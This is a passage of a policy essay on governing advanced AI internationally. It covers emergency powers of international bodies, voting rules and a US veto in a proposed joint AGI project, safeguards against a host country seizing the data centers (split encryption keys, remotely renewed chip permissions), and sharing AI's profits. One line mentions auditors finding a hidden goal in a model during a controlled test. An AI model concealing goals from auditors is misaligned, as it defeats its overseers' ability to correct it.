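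Thiel thinks some political force must restrain the Antichrist, a role theologians call the katechon. Religious critics dispute this. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel and the Politics of the Antichrist* replies that such a force is always close to becoming the Antichrist itself, and says the United States is in this position. The theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, traces the idea of the restrainer to pre-Christian religion. He had earlier argued that René Girard, Thiel's teacher, thought sincere faith was enough of a restraint.

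The first of these replies also works in secular terms. If the United States built superintelligence alone to avoid rule by a world authority, the American project might gain the power Thiel fears. His argument is as much a reason to worry about that project, or a private one, as about a treaty.

Thiel is right that fear can lead people to accept powers they would otherwise refuse, but the fear may still be justified. The fear of nuclear war was justified, but it didn't produce a world government. The Baruch Plan failed, and governments settled for inspections and a treaty. The Trump administration's hostility to "globalist" rules suggests that great powers would resist again. Thiel's argument is more convincing when applied to smaller, existing bodies that gain powers during a crisis.

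### Do international bodies give up emergency powers?

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen says a body uses emergency powers when it gives itself more discretion than its rules normally allow, restricts the rights of states or individuals, and justifies both by an exceptional threat. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examined three crises and found that the powers tended to become permanent in all of them. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, his summary of his book for E-International Relations, describes two further cases in which opponents forced a retreat.

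| Body and crisis | Power it assumed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 | Made lasting laws for every country | Kept it, and passed similar laws in 2004, 2014 and 2017 |
| World Health Organization (WHO), SARS, 2003 | Issued travel warnings without prior authority | Member states wrote emergency powers into its rules in 2005 |
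| European Union, debt crisis from 2010 | Made loans to countries such as Greece depend on deep spending cuts | Governments put strict loan conditions into an EU treaty |
| UN Security Council, after September 11, 2001 | Punished terror suspects without letting them appeal | Accepted limits after years of protests and court defeats |
| WHO, swine flu, 2009 | Declared a pandemic and led the emergency response | Accepted new restrictions after a backlash |

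The Security Council's lawmaking and its blacklists are useful to compare because most of its permanent members wanted to keep both powers. The lawmaking mainly restricted states, and governments continued to see terrorism as a grave threat. The blacklists denied individuals the right to defend themselves, and public alarm had faded by the time the dispute over them peaked. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down EU measures implementing the sanctions, and the Council later made concessions.

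Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that emergency powers last when supporters can persuade others that they are proportionate. This is easier while the threat seems serious and the powers appear to work without interfering too much with people's rights. International bodies also have features that favor permanence. Their most powerful members usually approve of the new powers, and a veto or unanimity requirement can prevent a repeal. In his view, such conditions make permanence more likely but don't guarantee it.

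Vabulas's (2020) review of Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) raises several difficulties. A power that outlasts a crisis may be a sensible reform that the crisis showed to be necessary, as some would say of the WHO's new rules. The support of powerful states may matter more than arguments about proportionality. A study of organizations that took emergency powers also offers little evidence of how often organizations fail to act when they should. Kreuder-Sonnen's own article cites the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when the WHO did too little.

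These cases show that emergency powers can last, but there are too few of them to establish how often that happens. None of these bodies had an army or anything like superintelligence, and in the cases where they backed down, they still depended on courts and governments they could not overrule.

If his explanation is right, an AI treaty's chip controls would be more likely to become permanent than its limits on researchers, because the chip controls would interfere less with individual rights. Secrecy would make both harder to remove, because opponents could not easily show that the danger had passed if only the inspectors and a few governments knew how dangerous the latest models were. Under the draft halt treaty, emergency changes expire after 30 days, which puts the burden on those who want to keep a power. This is better than requiring a vote to remove it.

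### Where unchecked power would sit

The four ways of controlling advanced AI would put different people in a position to abuse it.

| Control | Who might escape control | Who could still stop them | Relevant evidence | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Its chief executive or largest shareholders | The home government, courts and competitors | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days | That a company could use AI to defeat its own government |
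| One state | Its leader or the heads of the project | Legislature, courts, voters and other countries | Soldiers' refusals have helped stop attempts to seize power | That AI could replace enough soldiers and officials |
| Coalition | The board or its strongest member | Other members and countries outside | Powerful states have helped international bodies keep emergency powers | That allies could resist a member that hosts the project |
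| Universal authority | Its officials or a bloc that captures it | Member states, if they keep independent force | No direct precedent; the Security Council kept its lawmaking power | That it would become a lasting tyranny |

The evidence about private companies is mixed. Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive, days after the board fired him, shows that a board's legal authority may mean little if employees and investors oppose it. But a government, unlike a company board, has police and soldiers. A company would be most dangerous if its government depended on the company's AI for defense and could no longer inspect or replace that AI.

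An AI project run by a single state would have the government's force behind it from the start. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that Congress give an expert board the legal power to reject new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. The project would also protect whistleblowers and prepare for insiders' attempts to seize power. These measures could stop a reckless project manager, but they would be much weaker against a president who ignored the board, unless courts, soldiers and officials were still willing and able to enforce its decisions.

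The other governments in a coalition could resist such a president, but only if they have the means, such as the shut-off switches in Forethought's earlier plan. A member might be able to prevent a takeover if it has working data centers and a copy of the model, but with only a vote it could do no more than object.

A universal authority could represent more people than any of the others, but it would have no foreign rival to expose its failures or shelter its critics. Whether that makes it the most dangerous option depends on what it controls. If it only inspected chips and national governments kept their armies, those governments could expel its inspectors. If it also controlled the only superintelligence, member states might keep their votes and armies but be unable to stop it with either.

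## Votes, vetoes and shared control of the models

Governments that build AGI together have to agree on who decides what the AI may do. They also need a way to hold the strongest member to that agreement, because a country without access to the chips or the model can do little to enforce its vote.

### How voting rules divide power

A seat on a governing board lets a country speak and usually vote. Votes can be equal, as in the UN General Assembly, or weighted, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where they depend mostly on the size of a country's economy. A simple majority is more than half the votes, and a special majority is a higher share, such as two-thirds.

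A veto is the power to block a decision alone, and a country can have one even if no rule mentions it. The IMF needs 85 percent of the votes to change its rules. The United States is the only member with more than 15 percent, so it alone can block a change. Some bodies require two kinds of majority. Most European Union laws need the support of 55 percent of member states, which must also represent 65 percent of the EU's population.

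Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) compares how such bodies vote. It is a rough note based partly on conversations with language models, so its details may be unreliable. According to the note, about 45 percent of international organizations in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting with equal votes, 35 percent required unanimity and 20 percent weighted their votes. Weighted voting makes powerful countries more willing to join but gives weaker members less protection.

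Organizations tend to use their strictest voting rules for money, security and changes to their founding treaties. NATO, for example, requires unanimity. An AGI project would involve all three, so its members might also want unanimity, but that would make decisions difficult. If nine members each had a 90 percent chance, independently, of supporting a sensible proposal, all nine would support it only 39 percent of the time, while at least six would support it 99 percent of the time.

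### Who could decide what in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan, the joint project with nine founding members, gives votes in proportion to equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear for countries that are not members |
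| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have even if every other member opposed it.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any major decision alone, because everyone else together holds only 48 percent of the votes. Any four founders could also block one together, because only five would be left to agree. For example, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do this, as could the four chipmaking countries.

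If all the equity could vote, the nine founders together would hold 67 percent of the votes, barely more than the two-thirds needed for major decisions. They could make those decisions without any other country, but if even one founder disagreed, the others would usually need outside votes.

The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's plan lists the major decisions. They include:

- which company builds the AI
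- limits on the principles the AI follows, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- who may join and which outside countries are in good standing
- changes to the treaty and enforcement of its rules

Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list. The project's safety policy might cover it, and that policy would need a two-thirds vote. Otherwise the United States could decide alone, although the chance to pause is one of the main reasons to have a joint project. The United States could also block enforcement against itself, the same problem that vetoes cause when countries try to punish a great power under a treaty.

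The effect of a special majority depends on what happens when a vote fails. If deploying a model needs two-thirds, four worried founders can block it, but if stopping a model needs two-thirds, the United States can keep it running against everyone else's wishes. The draft treaty requires approval for deployment, the more cautious rule. Allies would do well to ask for the same rule for large training runs.

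### What happens to shares without votes

Companies could buy some of the 23 percent for sale, but their shares would carry no votes. It is unclear from the plan whether these shares would still count towards the total. If companies bought all 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the total would be 77 and the United States would have 52 / 77, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds.

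| Shares that count | US share of votes | Nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% reserved for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States could have 67.5 percent of the votes even before companies bought any shares, if unsold shares also carried no votes. Its share would fall below two-thirds if other countries bought slightly more than one of the 23 percentage points, bringing the total of voting shares above 78. But if the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies held just 12 points.

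The requirement for six founders to agree would still protect the allies, but it appears only in the plan's main text. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes, with no minimum number of founders, and the footnotes don't resolve the discrepancy. Under the treaty's wording, and with the recount, the United States could on its own change the treaty, release the model weights or declare that another country had lost its good standing.

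This looks like an oversight, but the treaty text is what would bind governments, so it would need the founders' rule.

Counting the non-voting shares in the total would protect the allies in a different way but make blocking much easier. If companies held 23 percent of the shares, countries could cast at most 77 percent of the votes, and a major decision would still need 66.7 percent. Opponents with just over 10 percent could then block it, compared with just over 33 percent if every share could vote.

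### How the real Intelsat reduced American control

The original Intelsat had a better rule for this problem. Its founding treaty of 1964, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), set the threshold for 14 kinds of important decision at the largest member's share of the vote plus 12.5 percentage points. If the project for AGI copied this rule and a recount raised the American share to 67.5 percent, the threshold would rise to 80 percent, and the United States would still need other members' votes.

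After 60 days without agreement, the extra votes required for some decisions on budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so European members could delay these decisions but could not block them permanently if those three sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Each country's share of the votes depended on its estimated use of the satellites. Forethought explains that the estimates included long-distance calls within a country, so calls between Hawaii and the mainland increased the American share. The United States began with 60.1 percent. New members could together take at most 17 percent, which came proportionally from the existing members' shares. Forethought says the American share could fall no lower than 50.5 percent, but reducing 60.1 percent by 17 percent gives 49.9 percent,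 so one of these figures must be slightly wrong.

The 1964 agreement was temporary. The United States had to call a conference on permanent terms, and did so on time in February 1969. By then there were about 69 members. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the members wanted an international organization "rather than a U.S. dominated one". Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the conference agreed on a text in May 1971.

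| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at the start | At most 40%, however much the United States used the system |
| Manager | Comsat, the company the US Congress had created | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Equal votes for all states | None | An assembly with one vote per state |

Intelsat's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) required a two-thirds majority in the assembly on matters of substance. The assembly could change the treaty, but on general policy it could only make recommendations to the other bodies. A board with weighted votes handled daily management.

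Negotiators also disagreed about what a failed vote would mean. Countries that wanted their own satellites outside Intelsat would ask the assembly for its opinion. According to a US State Department document, the American delegation would have treated a proposal as rejected if it failed to win two-thirds of the vote. On the other reading, the assembly could reject a proposal only by a two-thirds vote. An AGI treaty could avoid such a dispute by specifying what happens after every kind of failed vote.

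The permanent terms took effect three years after the target date of January 1970. The old terms stayed in force until then, which benefited the United States. It still gave up its dominant position, partly because it had cared most about early choices, such as what kind of satellite to build. It had also expected its technical lead to shrink.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will promise to share control later in return for a quick agreement. It is weaker evidence that the United States would keep such a promise after building AGI, because by then its lead might be growing and its partners might have little left to offer.

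### If the host country seizes the data centers

Suppose the joint project has just built AGI. Half of its chips are in the United States and half are in other founding countries. The American president declares an emergency, sends troops to the American data centers, expels the foreign staff and orders the company that builds the models to obey only the White House. A vote against this would not stop the troops, so the other founders would have to rely on safeguards already in place.

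Forethought suggests encrypting the model weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum version of the plan, mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method for dividing a secret number such as the key to the weights.

In a small example, the key is 7, and at least two of three countries must cooperate to recover it. The project draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 3. The countries receive the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and its starting height, which is the key. One point is consistent with any starting height. Real systems use huge numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one point reveals nothing about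 the key.

For a rule of six founders out of nine, the project would use the curve

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where s is the key and the other coefficients are random. Six points determine the curve, but five leave every possible key equally likely. Even a superintelligence could not work out the key from five points, because they don't contain the information.

Unlocking the model would take six parts of the key. The president would have only one, and the five English-speaking founders together would be one short. The other eight founders could unlock their own copy without American help. The troops could not use encrypted disks from the American data centers unless someone had copied the key.

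However, a model has to be decrypted to run efficiently, because methods for calculating with encrypted data are far too slow for frontier models. If the most capable model was running in the United States when the troops arrived, the government's engineers might be able to copy it from the chips' memory. Security features inside the chips would make this harder, but a government that has the machines can take as long as it likes to break them. The project could run its best model only outside the United States, but the United States would be very unlikely to agree. It could also split each running model between countries, but the model would probably be much slower because data would have to cross an ocean at every step.

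The second safeguard would be switches that let the leaders of all founding countries shut down the data centers. Soldiers could disconnect an ordinary remote switch, so it would be safer to use chips that stop working unless they receive a new digital permission every day, signed by several founders. Cutting the cable would also shut these chips down. To keep the chips running without permission, the president's engineers would have to alter them, which might take months if the chips were well designed.

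These switches could also cause unnecessary shutdowns. If each of nine leaders had a 2 percent chance a year of using one by mistake or losing control of it to a hacker, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be 17 percent a year. Requiring three leaders to act together would reduce this to below 0.1 percent, but would slow their response to a real seizure.

The forum version concedes that the United States might refuse shared switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would be easier for the United States to accept, but the other founders could not disable the seized half of the chips. They could keep working with the chips on their own soil if they had the model and people who knew how to run it, but they would probably fall behind, because the president could add private American data centers to the seized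 ones.

Auditors would be most useful before the seizure. For a project run by one country, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal audits that go beyond ordinary government oversight, and a team, separate from the people who manage the risk, that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development. In a joint project, auditors from several countries could work at every site. They might notice technicians making extra copies of the weights or testing ways around the switches. The auditors could do nothing more once troops had expelled them, so the founders could agree in advance to stop renewing the chips' permissions if that happened.

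An expiry date would not stop a seizure of the project. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. It doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would benefit from delay. The treaty could instead cap the American vote at 40 percent from the deadline until all parties agreed on other terms. But a president who expected to lose influence at the deadline might have more reason to seize the project before it. Five years could also be far too long if AGI led to superintelligence within a year.

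| Safeguard | What is proven | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Too few parts reveal nothing about the key | That a running model can be kept from the country that hosts it |
| Shut-off switches | Remote switches and digital signatures work | That chips can resist a government's engineers for long |
| Internal audit | Auditors have found a hidden goal in a controlled test | That they would notice a government's secret preparations |
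| Expiry date | Intelsat's members replaced their temporary terms | That a country with a decisive advantage would do the same |

The other founders would be in the strongest position if they had their own data centers, their own engineers and enough parts of the key to unlock their own copy of the model. They would then have something to bargain with even if every safeguard on American soil failed. But more people would also be able to leak or steal the model.

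### A coalition of democracies or a seat for every state

Forethought favors a coalition of democracies partly because several leaders are less likely than one to turn the project into a dictatorship. A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version of its essay, gives a simple model. If each leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting a dictatorship, and n of them would have to cooperate to create one, the chance that all of them want it is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20 percent for one leader and 0.16 percent for four.

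This assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the forum version, points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home, and warns against linked failures. If there were a 5 percent chance that the same authoritarian movement took over every member country, adding more democracies could never reduce the risk below 5 percent. The model also counts only the leaders who would have to agree, but one leader would be enough in the seizure described above.

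Including every country raises the question of how to count votes. With one vote per state, an Icelander would have more than 800 times the voting power of an American. Forethought worries that with one vote per person, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It therefore prefers fixed, weighted votes, but concedes that these could become very unfair as populations change.

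Forethought's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. It relies on the 24-country survey mentioned earlier, in which Forethought says 64 percent of people overall supported a strong leader or military rule, compared with 31 percent in the likely member countries. The countries it names match those in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). But Pew reports 31 percent as the median for all 24 countries, with support ranging from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India, and its report doesn't include the 64 percent figure. Forethought may have weighted countries by population, which would give India a large influence, but its footnotes don't show a calculation.

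The survey is weak evidence. Pew also asked people how to improve democracy in their country, and few proposed replacing it. The share who did reached 1 percent only in Greece, Israel and Spain. Support for a strong leader or military rule is also common in some of the countries Forethought would include. In South Korea, for example, 49 percent of people on the political right support at least one of the two. People who like strong leaders at home also may not want a foreign one to control the world's most powerful AI.

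A stronger argument against giving every state a seat is that a dictator's delegate would represent the dictator rather than the country's people, and might use the seat to weaken other countries' rights. But this doesn't justify leaving out India, Brazil or South Africa, whose people elect their governments. The nine founders would have seats because they share intelligence or make something essential to the chip supply chain, not because they are the only democracies.

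The people left out have good reason to object. India has almost a fifth of the world's population but would receive only about 1 percent of the equity through the reserved shares. New Zealand, a smaller founder with about 5 million people, would have nearly twice as much if the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent equally. India might not get a board seat without buying more shares, because a seat requires more than 1 percent of the *investment*. The project would promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty, but its members would decide which countries still deserved that promise. Forethought itself calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

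It defends this mainly as the best arrangement the United States would accept. Forethought's comparison of voting rules partly supports this. Developing countries resisted weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, and by Forethought's account the United States stayed out as a result. A fairer AGI project would have much less to govern without the United States, the leading AI developer. But the precedent doesn't show that nine founders are the most the United States would accept, and the terms it had in Intelsat became much less favorable after 1973.

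Intelsat's two bodies suggest a compromise. A small board with weighted votes could run the AGI project, while an assembly of all states could veto a few decisions that affect everyone, such as using AI against a country that isn't a member or extending the temporary terms. If these decisions needed two-thirds of 193 states, any 65 could block them, including a group of dictatorships. A veto that needed a majority of states would be harder to abuse, but it would give less protection to small groups of countries that the project treated badly.

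## Who owns advanced AI and who receives the gains

A country with no vote in an AGI project could still receive some of the profits. Whether it does depends on who owns the chips, models and companies, and on what the owners agree to share.

### Who starts ahead

According to estimates used by Abecassis and colleagues, the more than 160 countries outside the United States, China and the European Union have only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although this leaves out much of the Chinese government's spending. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 percent of the world's corporate spending on research and development.

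Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The UN Development Programme warned the same year that AI could reverse the long trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes some of the obstacles to sharing AI's benefits internationally. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent were online in 2023. Early in 2025, sending a million tokens (word fragments) to a leading model and getting a million back cost about $18. Doing this once a month would cost 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly.

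AI could also reduce the value of cheap labor, which is the main advantage many poorer countries have in world trade. India, for example, earns more than $200 billion a year by selling software and business services abroad, and AI can already do some of that work.

The gap might shrink without any agreement. Dennis and colleagues point out that most of the world can use freely downloadable models close to the frontier. But using these models doesn't give people a share in the ownership of AI. A clinic in Kenya that uses a free model may diagnose its patients better, while most of the profit from paid AI still goes to shareholders elsewhere.

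### How a safety agreement could widen the gap

A limit on new training protects companies that trained their models before it took effect. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under the draft halt treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a Brazilian company training a competitor could use only one hundredth as much computing. It could start from a free model, but the treaty would also limit how much further training the company could add.

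The established companies could then charge more, as in the earlier cartel example. Anyone who already owned many chips would also benefit if the treaty restricted production of new ones. The poorest countries would obey the same limits as the richest, but would have fewer models and chips to earn money from.

A full halt would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, and Scher and colleagues expect that the AI industry would lose money. A halt might protect millions of people in poor countries if advanced AI would otherwise have put them out of work. But it would also delay new medicines and other benefits that those countries need.

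A joint project with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to widen the gap, because it would keep developing more valuable AI and pay the profits to its shareholders. Forethought acknowledges that its Intelsat for AGI plan would let the United States entrench its dominance through a monopoly it largely controls. Under the draft treaty, only members could buy frontier chips, such as the H100 or better. Non-members that followed the rules could pay to use some of the project's models, but they would have little chance of building a competing service.

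### What governments could share

Benefit sharing means helping other countries gain from advanced AI through income, technology or access. It can be a form of aid or part of a bargain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a way to persuade countries behind the frontier to join a treaty. Certified members would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, which would give those countries another reason to join.

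| What members receive | What a country loses by leaving | What leverage the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Services that run on the provider's computers, possibly within hours | Can cut off, slow down or downgrade the service |
| Chips | Rented computing at once, or new chips and repairs later | Strong for rented chips, weaker for chips on the recipient's soil |
| Money from a common fund | Future payments | Depends on who pays into the fund and who controls it |
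| Equity | Future dividends, if the rules allow their suspension | Can freeze shares held under its laws |

Access to models is the easiest benefit to adjust. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefit sharing, suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best, or narrow models for tasks such as healthcare. The provider could monitor their use and limit their speed. These precautions reduce the risk of misuse, but they also leave the recipient country dependent on the provider. If the country's hospitals and tax offices came to rely on the model, the provider could threaten to switch it off.

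Chips offer more independence, because the recipient can train or adapt models for its own languages and needs. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could pool computing power, or that governments and companies could subsidize it. Cloud companies could check that nobody used the subsidized computing to train a dangerous model. But chips can also create new competitors, and in some models of AI races, helping a country catch up can encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

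A common fund could give recipients money to spend on schools, power lines or anything else. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. A fund could also pay for technology directly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems for countries that cannot build their own, much as international funds negotiate bulk prices for vaccines.

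Getting somebody to pay is difficult. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output. Companies may find this easier to promise before they have the money. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and planned to pass anything above the cap to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

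Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If AI destroyed jobs while making those companies rich, the fund's income would rise when people needed it most. Shares also give a country a legal claim, which is harder to take away than an annual grant. But a company's home government could still freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

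### The cost of leaving is also leverage

All four kinds of benefit raise B in the compliance condition G < p × (S + B), because a country that breaks the rules would lose them. Suppose a country expects to gain $20 billion from a secret AI project. Inspectors have a 40 percent chance of catching it in time, and the penalty would cost $10 billion, so the country expects to lose only $4 billion by cheating. If it would also lose membership benefits worth $50 billion, its expected loss rises to 0.4 × ($10 billion + $50 billion) = $24 billion, which is more than it expects to gain.

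The provider would weaken the safety agreement if it also threatened to withdraw those benefits over matters unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute or a UN vote. Suppose it demands concessions that cost the country $15 billion. Membership is then worth only $35 billion, the expected loss from cheating falls to $18 billion, and the secret project is profitable again.

The treaty could prevent some of this by letting only an independent body suspend benefits, and only for violations listed in advance. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests putting valuable resources in escrow with a third party, which would hand them over if the provider broke its promise. The two sides could also begin with small steps that are easy to reverse. The essay warns that none of this may work once one country is close to a decisive advantage, because that country might be able to break any promise without serious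 consequences. If other countries foresee that, they may refuse the deal from the start.

Benefits are also unlikely to be enough to persuade China. The essay distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power, and argues that China probably wouldn't give up its own advanced AI in return for payments that the United States could later stop. China might also want some control over the most advanced models. Smaller countries with no realistic chance of building frontier AI have less to give up, so benefits are more likely to persuade them.

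Making every benefit conditional also raises a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. It compares two inventions. In the 1600s the Chamberlen family of London kept its obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business, while women and babies died in difficult births. In 1959 Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread quickly.

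One of their five arguments is that technology can be the best practical way to meet people's basic rights to food, health and education. They accept that this argument is weaker once people's basic needs are met, so they also rely on others, such as the unfairness of being born in a poor country and the shared human knowledge behind every invention.

If individuals have this claim, it seems wrong to cut off their medicine because their government trained a forbidden model. A treaty could guarantee essentials such as medical AI to everyone and make only additional benefits conditional. This would weaken deterrence a little, but a dictator may not care much about losing medical AI.

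### The nuclear bargain and its record

The best precedent for offering countries benefits in return for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agree not to build nuclear weapons. The idea goes back to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these countries comply, and also provides training and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Its main fund for this is worth roughly €100 million a year and helps about 150 countries, an average of less than €1 million each. That amount can matter a great deal to a hospital but is unlikely to determine whether a government builds nuclear weapons.

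Larger bargains have had mixed results. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two main routes to bomb material. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production and was to receive two power reactors. The suppliers never finished the reactors, and North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment.

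Peaceful nuclear help can also make cheating easier. Canada supplied a research reactor for peaceful purposes to India, which never joined the treaty, and India used plutonium from it to make the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, though other researchers dispute how strong the connection is.

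After India's test, supplier countries tightened their export rules, which also made some technology harder for treaty members to obtain. In 2008 they made an exception that let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty. Members could reasonably question what they had gained from their own restraint. Dennis and colleagues add that the inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons has become more contentious over time.

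An AI agreement would need to offer more than the IAEA's technical help and reserve the main benefits for countries that follow the rules. Providers could avoid repeating Canada's mistake of supplying a reactor by selling access to a model that runs on their own computers, much like selling electricity. The recipient would get the service without the means to build a weapon, but would have no model of its own to fall back on if the provider cut off access.

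### How a trillion dollars would be divided

Suppose Intelsat for AGI makes a profit of $1 trillion a year and pays all of it to shareholders. Suppose also that 150 outside countries, with a total of 7 billion people, are in good standing. The table applies the shares in Forethought's plan and divides each group's income equally among its people.

| Group | Share | Yearly income | Average per person |
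|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | About $1,500 |
| The eight other founders | 15% | $150 billion | About $360 |
| Outside countries, divided by population | 5% | $50 billion | About $7 |
| Outside countries, divided equally | 5% | $50 billion | $333 million per country, or about $7 per person on average |
| Later investors | 23% | $230 billion | Depends on who buys the shares |

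The average person in an outside country would receive $14, and the average American would get about 100 times as much. One in ten people in the world lives on less than $3 a day, and $14 is less than five days' income for someone living on $3 a day. If the same $100 billion went only to that poorest tenth, each person would get about $120.

The half divided equally among countries favors those with small populations, rich or poor. Each country's $333 million share would be worth about $33,000 a person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, and about $2.50 a person in Ethiopia. India would receive about $10.7 billion in all, mostly from the half divided by population. That is about 5 percent of what India now earns from software and business services, so the money would replace little of that income if AI took over the work.

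Forethought's plan pays countries, so the money might not reach ordinary people. Dennis and colleagues mention direct cash transfers as an alternative, which would keep money away from corrupt officials but let foreign institutions decide how a large income was spent inside another country. A government funded by AI dividends might also care less about its taxpayers, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

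These figures overstate the members' advantage because members also pay for the project. Suppose building it costs $1 trillion and outside countries receive their 10 percent free. The United States would then pay 52/90 of the cost, or $578 billion. That is almost $1,700 per American, which the dividends would repay in about 13 months. If the project cost $10 trillion, repayment would take 11 years. If it failed, the members would bear the entire loss.

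Profit also leaves out much of the benefit. If the project discovered a malaria vaccine and sold it cheaply, people in Africa could gain far more than $14 each. Forethought's draft treaty promises outside countries "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but doesn't define a fair share. The members would have to decide later what it meant, and they would have an interest in keeping the share small.

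### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, goes much further than Forethought in opening AGI to outside investors. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Bostrom writes that the world is already partway to this model, because many AI companies and their suppliers trade on stock markets. He is not highly confident in the proposal, but thinks it is useful to compare with the others.

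In his single-company version, an American "AGI Corp" would buy up competitors or benefit from rules that held them back. Foreign governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The United States would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreign investors to sell their shares. The company could place some of its data centers abroad, which would make it harder for the US government to seize everything.

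Bostrom thinks the race could become a little less intense if China owned a large stake in AGI Corp. China would then share the profits even if it never caught up, and would have less to gain from sabotage. But he expects China would probably keep its own AI program as long as the United States could restrict exports of the best AI.

The main objection is that the shares would go mostly to people who already have money. The richest 1 percent already own almost half of the world's wealth. If the share price rose tenfold, a fund that had invested $10 billion would gain $90 billion, someone who had invested $100 would gain $900, and someone with no savings to invest would gain nothing.

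Bostrom replies that the alternatives could be even less equal. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Global wealth scores about 0.89, and he estimates that stocks score 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would score about 0.96, because 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it.

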